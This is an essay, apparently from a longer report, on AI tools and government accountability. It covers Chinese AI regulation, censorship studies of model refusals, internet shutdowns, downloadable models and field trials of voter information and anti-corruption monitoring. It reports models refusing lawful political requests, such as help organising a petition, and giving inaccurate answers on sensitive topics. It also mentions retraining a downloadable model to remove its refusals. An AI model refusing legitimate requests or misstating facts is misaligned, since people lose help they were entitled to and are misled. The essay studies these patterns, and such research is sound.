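
By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed China's national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC listed another 72 for March and April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. People in China therefore have many AI tools to choose from, but every filed service must follow the same political rules. Volunteers like those who built Rosie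 in Brazil would probably need the government's approval before offering the public a chatbot for checking the government.

The CAC also enforces the rules after launch. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on how they answered politically sensitive questions. In April 2026 the CAC began a new campaign against the misuse of AI. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), on the state portal China.org.cn, reports that the targets of the first phase included unregistered models and weak content filters. The authorities removed more than 14,000 AI products and nine open-source datasets. By 2 September they had dealt with another 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The companies behind four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, had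 tightened their review of training data and answers.

These totals do not measure political censorship, because the CAC did not say how much of what it removed was political. The second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, though the government also decides what counts as false.

### Iran, Russia and Turkey

Other governments limit access to AI mainly by controlling the internet connection rather than the model. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest annual internet freedom report from the American organisation Freedom House, describes how Iran cut most of its people off from the internet for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked the country in February 2026. In May, telecoms companies began selling "Internet Pro" packages that gave access to the global internet. These cost five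 times as much as ordinary service, and subscribers had to consent to surveillance. An Iranian reporter who used an AI model on a foreign server would have lost access to it for most of the war, and could have regained access only by accepting state surveillance.

Russia has drawn up a list of services, including state media and the state's messaging app, that must keep working when it shuts down the rest of the internet. A law passed in February 2026 lets the security service order shutdowns once the president has issued a decree. Mobile internet in Moscow was restricted for 19 days in March. That month, the authorities reportedly told internet providers to bar people who used VPNs, the usual way to get around a block. If the list included a domestic chatbot but no foreign ones, Russians would have only the domestic one during a crisis, when they would most need an independent source.

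Turkey's parliament took up a different method in April 2026, in a bill to keep children under 15 off social media. Everyone would have to prove their age through the government's digital identity system, which would tie each account to a real name. The bill does not cover AI services and had not passed by the end of May. But Turkey routinely jails people for criticising President Erdoğan online, so a similar rule for chatbots would discourage people from asking about him.

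Elected governments can also turn AI laws against their critics. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to deliberately spread AI-generated disinformation, with an exception for journalism. In May 2026 the authorities nonetheless used the law to detain two online journalists, apparently because they had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said AI had generated the video.

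### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek, the newest, refused about 36 per cent. The American models refused less than 3 per cent of the time.

The wrong answers are more worrying than the refusals for anyone using a model to check a government, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

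Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models might do badly because of their training data or technical limits rather than government rules. They also asked the questions in English, and found that the language mattered much less than where a model came from. On 30 less sensitive questions, Chinese and American models differed much less. Both results suggest deliberate restriction, but the study cannot prove that regulation is the cause.

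In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested newer models more precisely. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused the requests in English.

| | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in an invented place |
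|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small downloadable models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for Chinese cities. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42 per cent of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. This is a serious limit for civic groups, which have to organise people as well as inform them.

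Counting refusals can understate the problem. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the models often avoided the request without refusing it, for instance by sending the user to official channels. Such replies made up 23 per cent of answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. A low overall refusal rate can also hide which topics a model refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that on material from Wikipedia, GPT-4.1 had a refusal rate of 3.9 per cent and DeepSeek, tested in English, 2.5 per cent. But the topics DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

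### American models are affected too

American models also refused more often when a request concerned China. A wider test suggests that this happens with other repressive governments too. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial models, most of them American, for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 per cent of those about countries that do not. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, so the models were not simply applying the user's local law.

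Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing that country's law against insulting him. Other models claimed a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles. A model's explanation for a refusal is therefore poor evidence of the real reason. The Oversight Board could not establish whether the refusals came from training data, safety training or a deliberate restriction.

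A state can plausibly influence a foreign model without controlling the company that makes it, by publishing enough material that ends up in the training data. A study in Nature of China's state-coordinated media identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in a dataset used to train language models (Fortune, 2026). Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from those media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent.

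All these studies tested general knowledge or help with political activity. None asked a model to search a ministry's contracts or logs, and a model that refuses to write a protest flyer may still add up invoices correctly. Overseers can test a tool on this kind of work with Liu and colleagues' method. They could give it two copies of the same file, one naming their own minister and the other a foreign minister. If the tool reports an unlawful order only in the copy naming the foreign minister, they need a different tool.

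### The Beijing experiment

Even people who can get an uncensored tool may not use it to learn about their government. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (journal version 2019), tested this with about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing between November 2015 and April 2017. They set aside 331 who already used software to get round censorship and divided the other 1,476 at random:

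- 313 got free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months.
- 650 got the same access, plus encouragement to read foreign news for the first four months.
- 328 got the encouragement without the access.
- 185 got neither.

The encouragement began with newsletters about blocked news sites, which the students received for two months. For the next two months, they could win $2.50 on each of four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times.

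Free access alone changed little. Only 55 per cent of those students activated the software, whereas 86 per cent of students who won a free video-service account activated it within a week. Those who used the software spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Fear was probably not the main reason, since many students used the software to watch pornography after being told that the researchers were logging their activity.

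The quizzes got students to read more news, but the newsletters had no effect. During the quiz phase, encouraged students who had activated the software spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the Times site. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and read more in weeks with more censored news. At the end of the experiment, 23 per cent of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid to renew access.

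Their views changed as well. They knew more about censored events and were more pessimistic about the economy. Their trust in the government was 21 per cent lower than that of students without access, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. They were more likely to plan to study abroad but no more likely to protest, so informing citizens may not be enough to make them act.

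The knowledge spread slowly. When a student learned about a censored event from foreign news, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang estimate that censorship could survive even if many more students got free access, but if all of them also got the encouragement, the whole student body would become informed. That estimate assumes the government would not react, which is unlikely.

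The result counts against simply handing out AI tools. At the retail price of $25 a month, each student's access was worth $450, while the quiz prizes came to at most $10. A funder with a fixed budget might do better to equip fewer people and spend more on getting them to use the tool. An email announcing the tool would probably achieve as little as the newsletters did. It would be better to give people a first task with an answer they can check, such as finding out whether their town paid more for a road than neighbouring towns did.

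The lesson applies less to reporters and auditors, who already have a reason to look. The students were also an elite group, and reading a newspaper differs from using a chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about a delayed pension may learn about a ministry's failings without looking for political news, so a general-purpose chatbot might inform people who would never visit a news site.

### Who gets the best models, and when

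Companies also decide who can use their models. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. These limits are meant to keep powerful AI from rival states and their companies, but country-wide blocks also shut out journalists and dissidents. Large organisations may get around the blocks, while a lone reporter has fewer ways to do so. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* describes a White House memo accusing China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models.

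In the United States, the executive branch may get new models before its overseers do. Forethought says that a recent executive order will give at least some parts of the government access to frontier models (the most capable ones) up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This is apparently the order on frontier AI innovation and security included in the June issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

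Early access has a good purpose if officials use it to test models for dangerous abilities. But if a company releases a better model every 90 days, an agency that gets each one 30 days early has a better model than everyone else a third of the time. This lead matters little for searching old records, which will still be there a month later, but more for finding software flaws or planning an operation that will be over within the month. Congress could ask that its auditors get each model on the same day as the agencies they audit, though it would also have to speed up its own slow approvals of new tools.

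Overseers may also depend on a company they are supposed to check. If a regulator investigates an AI company using that company's model, the company may be able to see what the regulator is searching for, or withdraw the service. The model's answers might also favour its maker, and nobody would notice unless they compared them with another model's. The Oversight Board, which exists to hold Meta to account, ran its tests through Google's and Microsoft's commercial services while assessing Google's models. The simplest protection is to have contracts with at least two competing suppliers and run important searches on each supplier's model. For the most sensitive searches, overseers need a model that no supplier can monitor or switch off.

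### Downloadable models

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model themselves. The developer cannot see their questions or cut off their access, and the model keeps working when the government shuts down the internet. An Iranian newspaper that had downloaded a model before the war could have kept using it to search the records it already held.

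Downloading a model does not remove the censorship its developer trained into it. The two small downloadable models that Liu and colleagues tested, one American and one Chinese, still refused more often when a request concerned China. This increase was much smaller than for the four larger Chinese models, which may mean that companies add part of the censorship to their online services. But the downloadable models were also much smaller than the others, so the comparison cannot show whether they do.

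Users can retrain a downloadable model, which they cannot do with most commercial ones. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Retraining can remove refusals more easily than it can add facts missing from the original data, so overseers should still test the new version for errors.

Downloadable models also tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones, and the strongest downloadable models need expensive hardware. Whether that matters depends on how likely overseers are to lose access to commercial models. Suppose that a commercial model recognises 80 per cent of incriminating pages and a downloaded one recognises 50 per cent. The downloaded model is the better choice if the commercial one is available less than 62.5 per cent of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.8). An American newspaper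 should therefore usually prefer the commercial model, but a Russian newspaper might not. If the commercial model is available half the time, an office that keeps the downloaded one in reserve would recognise 65 per cent of the pages on average, more than with either alone.

A government can make downloading harder, as China did when it removed the nine datasets, and it can punish people for having the equipment. Iranian authorities violently arrested a man accused of owning a Starlink satellite terminal, and he died. A model on an ordinary laptop is easier to hide than a satellite dish, but ordinary laptops run only small models well.

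The strongest argument against downloadable models is that they can be misused. Criminals can remove the safety training, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Principals can use these models too, including principals whom commercial suppliers would refuse. These are serious reasons for a company to hesitate before publishing a model that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, but much weaker reasons for a newspaper or a parliament to avoid models that are already public, since one more careful user adds almost nothing to the danger.

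## Telling citizens what their rulers did

The Beijing students who read foreign news came to trust their government less, but they were no more likely to protest. Citizens of a democracy have an easier way to respond, because they can vote. For information about a politician's conduct to change someone's vote, the voter has to:

1. receive the information
2. understand it
3. believe it
4. learn something new from it
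5. care about it
6. have a better candidate to vote for.

Losses multiply across these steps, as they do along the chain from record to consequence. If each voter has an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of the six steps, about 5 per cent of voters pass them all.

### Six coordinated trials

Journals prefer striking results, so a few published successes can make voter information look more powerful than it is. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa I, a coordinated set of trials designed to avoid this problem. The researchers fixed their main analysis in advance and promised to publish whatever they found. They completed six of the seven planned trials, one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico, and two in Uganda.

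In each trial, less than two months before an election, researchers privately gave randomly chosen voters facts about the politician or party in office, by leaflet, text message or video. The facts in Benin covered how actively legislators took part in debates, and those in Brazil and Mexico covered how mayors had spent public money. The messages also compared the incumbent with other politicians.

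Across 24,007 observations, the information made no clear difference to votes or turnout. Support for the incumbent rose by 0.6 percentage points when the facts were better than voters had expected and by 0.4 points when they were worse, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. The trials could reliably detect only a change in about 5 of every 100 votes, so they do not rule out a small effect that might decide a close election.

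Voters did not already know the facts, since what they had believed about their politicians was almost unrelated to how the politicians had performed. Some voters had trouble understanding the information, but Dunning and colleagues think the most important failure was that voters who received the facts did not, on average, change their view of how honest or hard-working the politician was. This was true whether or not they found the source credible. A voter may accept, for example, that her mayor's accounts are irregular but assume that every mayor's are.

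Three of the trials also tested giving people the information in public, where they could see that their neighbours had heard it too. Good news shared this way raised support for incumbents substantially, though one trial accounts for most of the effect. Bad news still made no clear difference.

### Leaflets in Mexico and report cards in Delhi

Bad news about rulers can also persuade people not to vote. *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (Chong, De La O and colleagues, 2015) studied 2,360 voting precincts in 12 Mexican municipalities. About a week before the 2009 local elections, teams delivered leaflets door to door in 450 of them. In 150 of these, the leaflet showed what share of a federal infrastructure fund the mayor had spent corruptly, according to official audits. In the other 300, it described the mayor's spending but did not mention corruption.

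Compared with the other leaflets, the corruption leaflets reduced turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from 52 per cent. The mayor's party lost votes equal to 0.4 per cent of registered voters, and its challengers lost 0.9 per cent. Each side lost about one vote in 40, so the parties' shares of the votes cast hardly changed, and the mayor's party was probably no more likely to lose.

Turnout fell by 7 points where the leaflet said the mayor had misspent more than two-thirds of the money. However, this group had only two municipalities, and turnout barely changed where corruption was moderate, so this is weak evidence that worse news lowers turnout more.

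Most people seem to have learned little from the corruption leaflets. A survey after the election found that the leaflets had not changed the share of people who thought the local government was dishonest, except where the reported corruption was highest. The leaflets also had larger effects where the challenger had been a local legislator, one of the most discredited jobs in Mexican politics. This fits the idea that voters decided nobody on the ballot would be less corrupt.

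*Do Informed Voters Make Better Choices?* (Banerjee, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial in Delhi that gave voters information about challengers as well as the incumbent. Before the 2008 state election, researchers arranged for households in 200 randomly chosen slums to receive a free newspaper containing a report card. The card covered the incumbent's work in the legislature, attendance at committees and spending of local development money. It also listed the wealth, education and criminal record of the incumbent and the two main challengers. Another 575 slums received nothing.

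Turnout rose from 57.5 to 59.5 per cent, and parties were 19 per cent less likely to buy votes with cash. Incumbents' average vote share did not change, but those who had performed badly or faced better-qualified challengers lost votes. Voters focused on the facts closest to their own lives. They rewarded attendance at the committees that oversee the police and subsidised food shops, but not at the legislature. They also responded to an incumbent's spending in slums, but not to total spending.

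The Delhi card may have worked better than the Mexican leaflets because it helped people choose between candidates. Delhi and Mexico differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove this, but it is a good reason for anyone building a tool for voters to include the challengers' records.

### When local stations carry the news

Audits of the same Mexican fund had a clearer effect on votes when local broadcasters could report them. In *Publicizing Malfeasance*, Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2020) compared parties whose mayors' audits came out before an election with parties whose mayors had behaved similarly but whose audits came out afterwards. They also compared neighbouring precincts in the same municipality that received different numbers of local radio and television stations, for reasons such as hills or antenna power.

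Each additional local station reduced the vote share of the mayor's party by about 1 percentage point if the audit put the mayor among the worst quarter for spending the money on projects that did not help the poor. If the audit found no unauthorised spending, each additional local station raised the party's share by up to 0.6 points. Stations based outside the municipality had no such effect. Local stations also made no significant difference where voters could receive 20 or more outside stations, perhaps because people listened to the outside stations instead.

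Neighbouring Mexican precincts are more alike than the Brazilian towns with and without local radio, so Larreguy and colleagues have better evidence than the Brazilian study that the stations themselves mattered. But they did not know who had listened to which report, and most of their precincts were in large cities.

Mass media may influence voters more than leaflets do, possibly because broadcasters reach many people at once, shape the debate and help voters coordinate. Someone who hears about a corrupt mayor on the local station knows that her neighbours have probably heard it too, so voting against him seems less futile.

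### Patients and clinics in Uganda

Citizens can also pressure the people who provide public services without waiting for an election. In a trial that began in Uganda in 2004, local organisations held two rounds of village meetings to encourage people to monitor their health clinic. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson reported in *Power to the People* (2009) that a year later, villagers were more involved in monitoring, health workers seemed to be working harder, and fewer young children had died.

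A larger trial modelled on this one began ten years later. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, followed 187 Ugandan health centres and 7,288 households. The programme gave each community a report card comparing its centre with the district average. Villagers and staff met separately to discuss the card, then together to agree what each side would do.

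Twenty months later, villagers were not monitoring or pressing staff any more than before. They did not use the centres more, and child deaths had not fallen compared with places outside the programme. Care did improve slightly. For example, health centres in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines.

Raffler and colleagues compare six trials of similar programmes:

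| Country and year the programme began | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | More citizen pressure? | More use of clinics? | Fewer child deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | No | No |
| India (Uttar Pradesh), 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
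| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | Yes |

They argue that the programmes saved lives only where health was very poor to begin with. Getting more sick children to a clinic can prevent many deaths where few of them go, but the gain is smaller where more families already seek treatment. Child deaths also fell in the worst-off areas of the 2014 trial.

This explanation fits the results on deaths well, but not those on citizen pressure, which did not increase in Sierra Leone even though more children were dying there than in Uganda in 2004. The first Ugandan trial is the only one of the six to report that villagers put more pressure on staff, so treating that result as typical is risky.

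Ugandan villagers had little reason to pressure health workers, because they could not punish those who ignored them. Staff could also blame the government for shortages, often correctly, and a report card did not show who was at fault. Fewer than 20 per cent of households in the later programme's villages had heard of the joint meetings. But the meetings in the first trial also reached only a small minority of households, so low attendance alone cannot explain the difference.

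The improvement in care was nearly twice as large where local government health officials attended the meetings. Nobody assigned officials to meetings at random, so they may have gone to places that were already improving. Still, it makes sense that staff would respond to people who could discipline them.

AI could help villagers work out who was at fault. A tool that compared the medicines delivered to a clinic with its stock records could distinguish a late delivery from a theft. But it would still have to send the result to an official who could act on it.

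### What conversation adds

A chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can explain an unfamiliar term or respond to a reader's doubt. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversation helps in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

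A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by about 3 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, or 41 per cent more. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, so the advantage of conversation seems to come mostly from the exchange itself. The most effective instruction to the models was to provide facts and evidence.

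However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One method used a second model to pick, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. A civic group that judged its chatbot by how many people turned against a corrupt mayor would give its developers a reason to use such methods. The group should instead have the chatbot choose the most accurate reply and show the audit page behind each claim, even though some users will remain unconvinced.

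Later experiments suggest that persuasion by AI is powerful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI did better than skilled people, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that it can also affect what people do. But a tool that reports on a mayor has to keep to what he did, so it can't choose whichever argument works best, as a persuader can.

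Party loyalty makes bad news about a politician especially hard to accept. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers gave a GPT-4.1 chatbot a party and a position on an issue, then had American Democrats and Republicans talk to it. Hostility fell when the chatbot did not fit their expectations of the other party. A tool might gain trust by showing that it criticises politicians on both sides, though this experiment did not test that.

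People may also resent AI that contacts them uninvited. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them through either a person or a chatbot. It reports a penalty for using AI. The result may not apply to chatbots that people open to ask their own questions.

### Chatbots that advise voters

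Voting advice applications ask people about policies and show them which parties agree with them. A few developers have begun to add chatbots. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a prototype said the conversation made difficult terms easier to follow. When asked whether they understood the political landscape better, they gave a median rating of 5 out of 7.

That is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much they have learned. Daily users of AI chatbots were also more than twice as likely as people who rarely or never used them to report a larger gain in knowledge. If knowledge tests confirmed this, the tool might widen the gap between people comfortable with AI and everyone else.

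*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) tested what people in the United States and India knew about issues such as crime and air quality before and after they discussed them with a chatbot. The study concludes that how actively people took part, and how capable they felt, mattered more than the chatbot's explanations. A tool that has users guess what their mayor spent on roads before showing them the figure might therefore teach them more than a well-written summary would.

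These chatbots mostly inform voters about what parties promise or about policy in general. To check a ruler, voters also need to know what the government did. Developers could add audit reports, voting records and spending data to the chatbots, but nobody appears to have tested whether a chatbot with this information changes how people vote.

### Which steps AI can improve

AI's clearest advantage is at the second step, understanding, because it can explain a 200-page audit in simple language and answer questions about it. It can also help people find the facts that matter to them. The voters in Delhi, for example, cared about spending in slums, and a chatbot could tell each person what the council had spent on her street, if the council publishes that figure.

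The effect on belief is less certain. The persuasion experiments mostly measured opinions about issues, while in Metaketa I voters' opinions of their politicians hardly changed. If a voter says that all mayors steal, a chatbot could show her how her mayor compares with others. But the Metaketa messages already included such comparisons, so any larger effect would have to come from the conversation itself.

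AI does little about the first step if people do not ask. It also cannot provide a better candidate or make an election competitive. In Uganda, the average winning margin in sub-county council elections was 52 percentage points, so a few thousand better-informed voters would rarely have threatened a councillor's seat.

Conversations with AI also have the weakness of being private, like the leaflets in Metaketa I. A woman who learns from a chatbot that her mayor diverted money doesn't know whether her neighbours have heard. It would therefore make sense to give the main finding to local radio stations and newspapers, and to offer the chatbot to people who want to check the finding or ask what it means for them.

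### Are leaflets a fair test?

People consult AI repeatedly and usually for a practical reason, whereas a leaflet arrives once, whether or not anyone wants it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5 per cent of what users did in political conversations with AI. Someone who needs help with a tax form or a benefit claim already cares how well the office handling it performs, while someone who is sent a leaflet may not.

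Repetition could also make the effect last. If one conversation shifts an opinion by 10 points and 40 per cent of any shift survives each month, less than 1 point remains after three months. If the person has such a conversation every month and the effects add up, the shift just before each new one approaches 6.7 points. Real effects would probably weaken with repetition, and the conversations might not all push opinion in the same direction.

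However, leaflet trials are too generous a test in one respect, because researchers deliver the information to people who would never have looked for it. If one voter in ten uses a tool and it persuades one user in ten to switch from the incumbent to the main challenger, 1 per cent of voters switch and the incumbent's lead falls by 2 percentage points. The average margin of victory in the municipalities that Chong and colleagues studied was 8 points.

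Leaflets also arrive too late to change what the politician does. *Public Information is an Incentive for Politicians* (Banerjee, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2019) reports another experiment in Delhi, in which researchers gave politicians advance notice. In 2010, they told randomly chosen city councillors that a newspaper would report on their performance just before the next election, two years later. In wards with many slums, these councillors increased their spending on what poor residents wanted by 0.6 standard deviations, a substantial change.

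Some councillors also received private information about public services. In a later version of the paper, Banerjee and the same colleagues conclude that the public report cards motivated councillors but the private information did not. Parties also considered the published record when they chose candidates, so councillors had reason to worry about it even if few voters read the newspaper.

The most useful trial of a civic AI tool would therefore start long before an election. Researchers could introduce the tool in randomly chosen towns two years ahead, and tell the mayors in half of those towns that residents could use it to ask about the mayors' spending. They could then measure how many people used the tool, what the mayors spent and how people voted. If the mayors who were told spent public money better than those who weren't, the tool would have helped even without changing any votes.

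## Turning findings into consequences

A mayor who knows that residents can question an AI tool about his spending has reason to behave better only if he expects trouble when they find something wrong. The trouble he should expect from an abuse, known as the expected sanction, is

d × a × L

where d is the chance that someone detects the abuse, a is the chance that someone with the power to punish it then does so, and L is how much the penalty costs him. AI tools for overseers mostly raise d, and how much that achieves depends on a and L.

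### Detection or enforcement

Suppose that principals commit 100 abuses. Overseers find 20 per cent of them, and courts or other authorities punish 10 per cent of those, so two abuses are punished. Perfect detection would raise this to 10 and perfect enforcement would raise it to 20, so improving enforcement has more potential in this example. If the detection rate were lower than the punishment rate, improving detection would have more.

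| Found | Punished once found | Punishments now | With perfect detection | With perfect enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 30% | 30% | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 50 | 10 |

However, no funder can make detection or enforcement perfect, so costs matter too. In the first row, the same money might pay for an AI tool that raises detection from 20 to 60 per cent, or for prosecutors who raise the chance of punishment from 10 to 15 per cent. The tool would lead to six punishments and the prosecutors to three. Cheap AI can therefore make detection the better investment even where enforcement is weaker. But this assumes that the authorities can handle three times as many cases, and if they lack the staff, the number of punishments will stay at two.

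The size of the penalty matters too. If 2 per cent of abuses end in punishment, only a penalty more than 50 times as large as his gain will deter a calculating principal. A large enough fine could deter an official who takes small bribes, but it is hard to think of a penalty that would deter a president who gains another ten years in office.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared official audits with checks by ordinary villagers. The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road, typically as part of a project worth about $8,800. Before work began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit them, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. In a separate random draw, some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials had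 to account for the money. Others received the invitations with anonymous comment forms, and staff read out a summary of the comments at each meeting.

To estimate theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and measured how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken then compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent.

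About 28 per cent of the money was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit and 19 per cent in those with one. Estimates of the reduction range from 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method and the spending included. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent, but neither they nor the comment forms clearly reduced the total amount missing.

Villagers did protect money owed to them personally. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, which were a much larger part of the budget. Comment forms reduced losses only where schools distributed them. Neighbourhood heads seem to have given the forms mainly to people who already liked the project.

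The auditors seldom had enough evidence to punish anyone, so enforcement from above may not fully explain the result. They found problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure such as missing receipts, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The auditors also read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials risked public shame. An earlier version of the study estimated that only about 6 per cent of the money went missing in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. Every audited village had a public reading, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the auditors from the effect of publicity.

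Officials also adapted to the audits. The auditors did not check who was hired, and in audited villages the project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Even so, each audit reduced theft by about $468 and cost about $335.

### Watching officials with and without a warning

The political scientist Paul Lagunes has tested more directly whether monitoring needs support from someone in charge. In the Mexican city of Querétaro, he reviewed 100 new applications for building permits. Officials knew he was checking 50 of them but not that he was also checking the other 50. Lagunes (2016), in *Monitoring Corruption in Mexico*, reports that 63 per cent of applications contained a significant irregularity, and that officials rejected only 19 per cent of those.

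Lagunes (2015), in *Monitoring as a Democratic Imperative*, concludes that a watchful eye works only when "accompanied by a cracking whip". In his study, officials treated monitored and unmonitored applications almost alike for eight weeks. Lagunes then gave the city's leaders an interim report, and the head of the buildings department told his staff to be more careful. After that, officials spent longer on the monitored applications, found more irregularities in them and rejected more of them.

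This is suggestive evidence from a single office. Lagunes did not choose the timing of the warning at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. The warning may also have worked by convincing staff that somebody was reading the reviews. The head of the department wanted the study and had given Lagunes full access to its files. A reader of his article pointed out that a corrupt superior could instead use audit findings to extort money from subordinates.

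In a larger trial in Peru, described in *Guardians of Accountability*, Lagunes (2019) studied 200 district governments that were building roads, markets and other small public works. Half received letters saying that the civic group Proética was monitoring specific projects with the support of the comptroller general, the country's main anti-corruption authority. The two organisations each sent two letters over 14 months, according to Kamur, in *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru*.

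Projects in the districts that received letters cost about 15 per cent less, and officials finished them at nearly the same rate as elsewhere. Unmonitored projects in the same districts were no more expensive than the monitored ones, so officials had apparently not just moved the corruption to projects nobody was watching. The trial cost at most $130,000 and seems to have saved nearly $9 million. But no district received letters from Proética alone, so nobody can tell how much the comptroller's support added.

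Lagunes also audited property tax assessments in New York City, this time without a threat of punishment, and found no effect. The lack of a threat may explain this result. In *Paul Lagunes, The Eye and the Whip*, a review of the book on all three experiments, Taylor (2023) notes that Lagunes and his co-author give another explanation, that there may have been too little corruption to detect. Brazil's audit lottery provides better evidence that penalties matter, since the risk of legal action explained most of the fall in corruption there.

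### Voice and teeth

Fox (2015), in *Social Accountability*, draws a similar lesson from 25 quantitative evaluations, mostly of programmes that help citizens monitor public services. He finds mixed results for "tactical" programmes, which give local people information and rely on them to act. "Strategic" programmes look much more promising. They also make it safer for people to act together, which Fox calls "voice", and strengthen the government's ability to respond, which he calls "teeth".

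One of his examples is India's rural employment scheme, which provides for public hearings to check how officials have run it. In Rajasthan, where activists had pioneered such hearings, local politicians blocked the state government's efforts to hold them. The government of Andhra Pradesh bypassed local politicians and had its own civil servants organise the hearings. The scheme worked better there than in states that held no hearings or let politicians control them.

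Fox classified these programmes after their results were known, which makes it easy to see a strategy in whatever succeeded. He also counts the first trial of village meetings about Ugandan health clinics as a success, but a larger later trial failed to increase pressure from citizens. He compares a small local trial to a vaccine dose that is too low. The comparison is fair, but it could be used to excuse almost any failure. His review supports pairing a civic tool with a responsive official more strongly than it supports any particular way of doing so.

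Fox also warns against asking only whether a programme works. At most a third of Mexico's regional food councils oversaw a rural food programme independently, yet those councils represented millions of poor people.

### How public knowledge can create power

Overseers' enforcement power depends on other people's cooperation, though the argument so far has treated it as something overseers either have or lack. Even a supreme court relies on police, banks and clerks to carry out its judgments, and they obey partly because they expect everyone else to. A ruler relies on such people too, and he falls if enough of them stop cooperating at once. On this view, publicising a breach can create the power to punish it.

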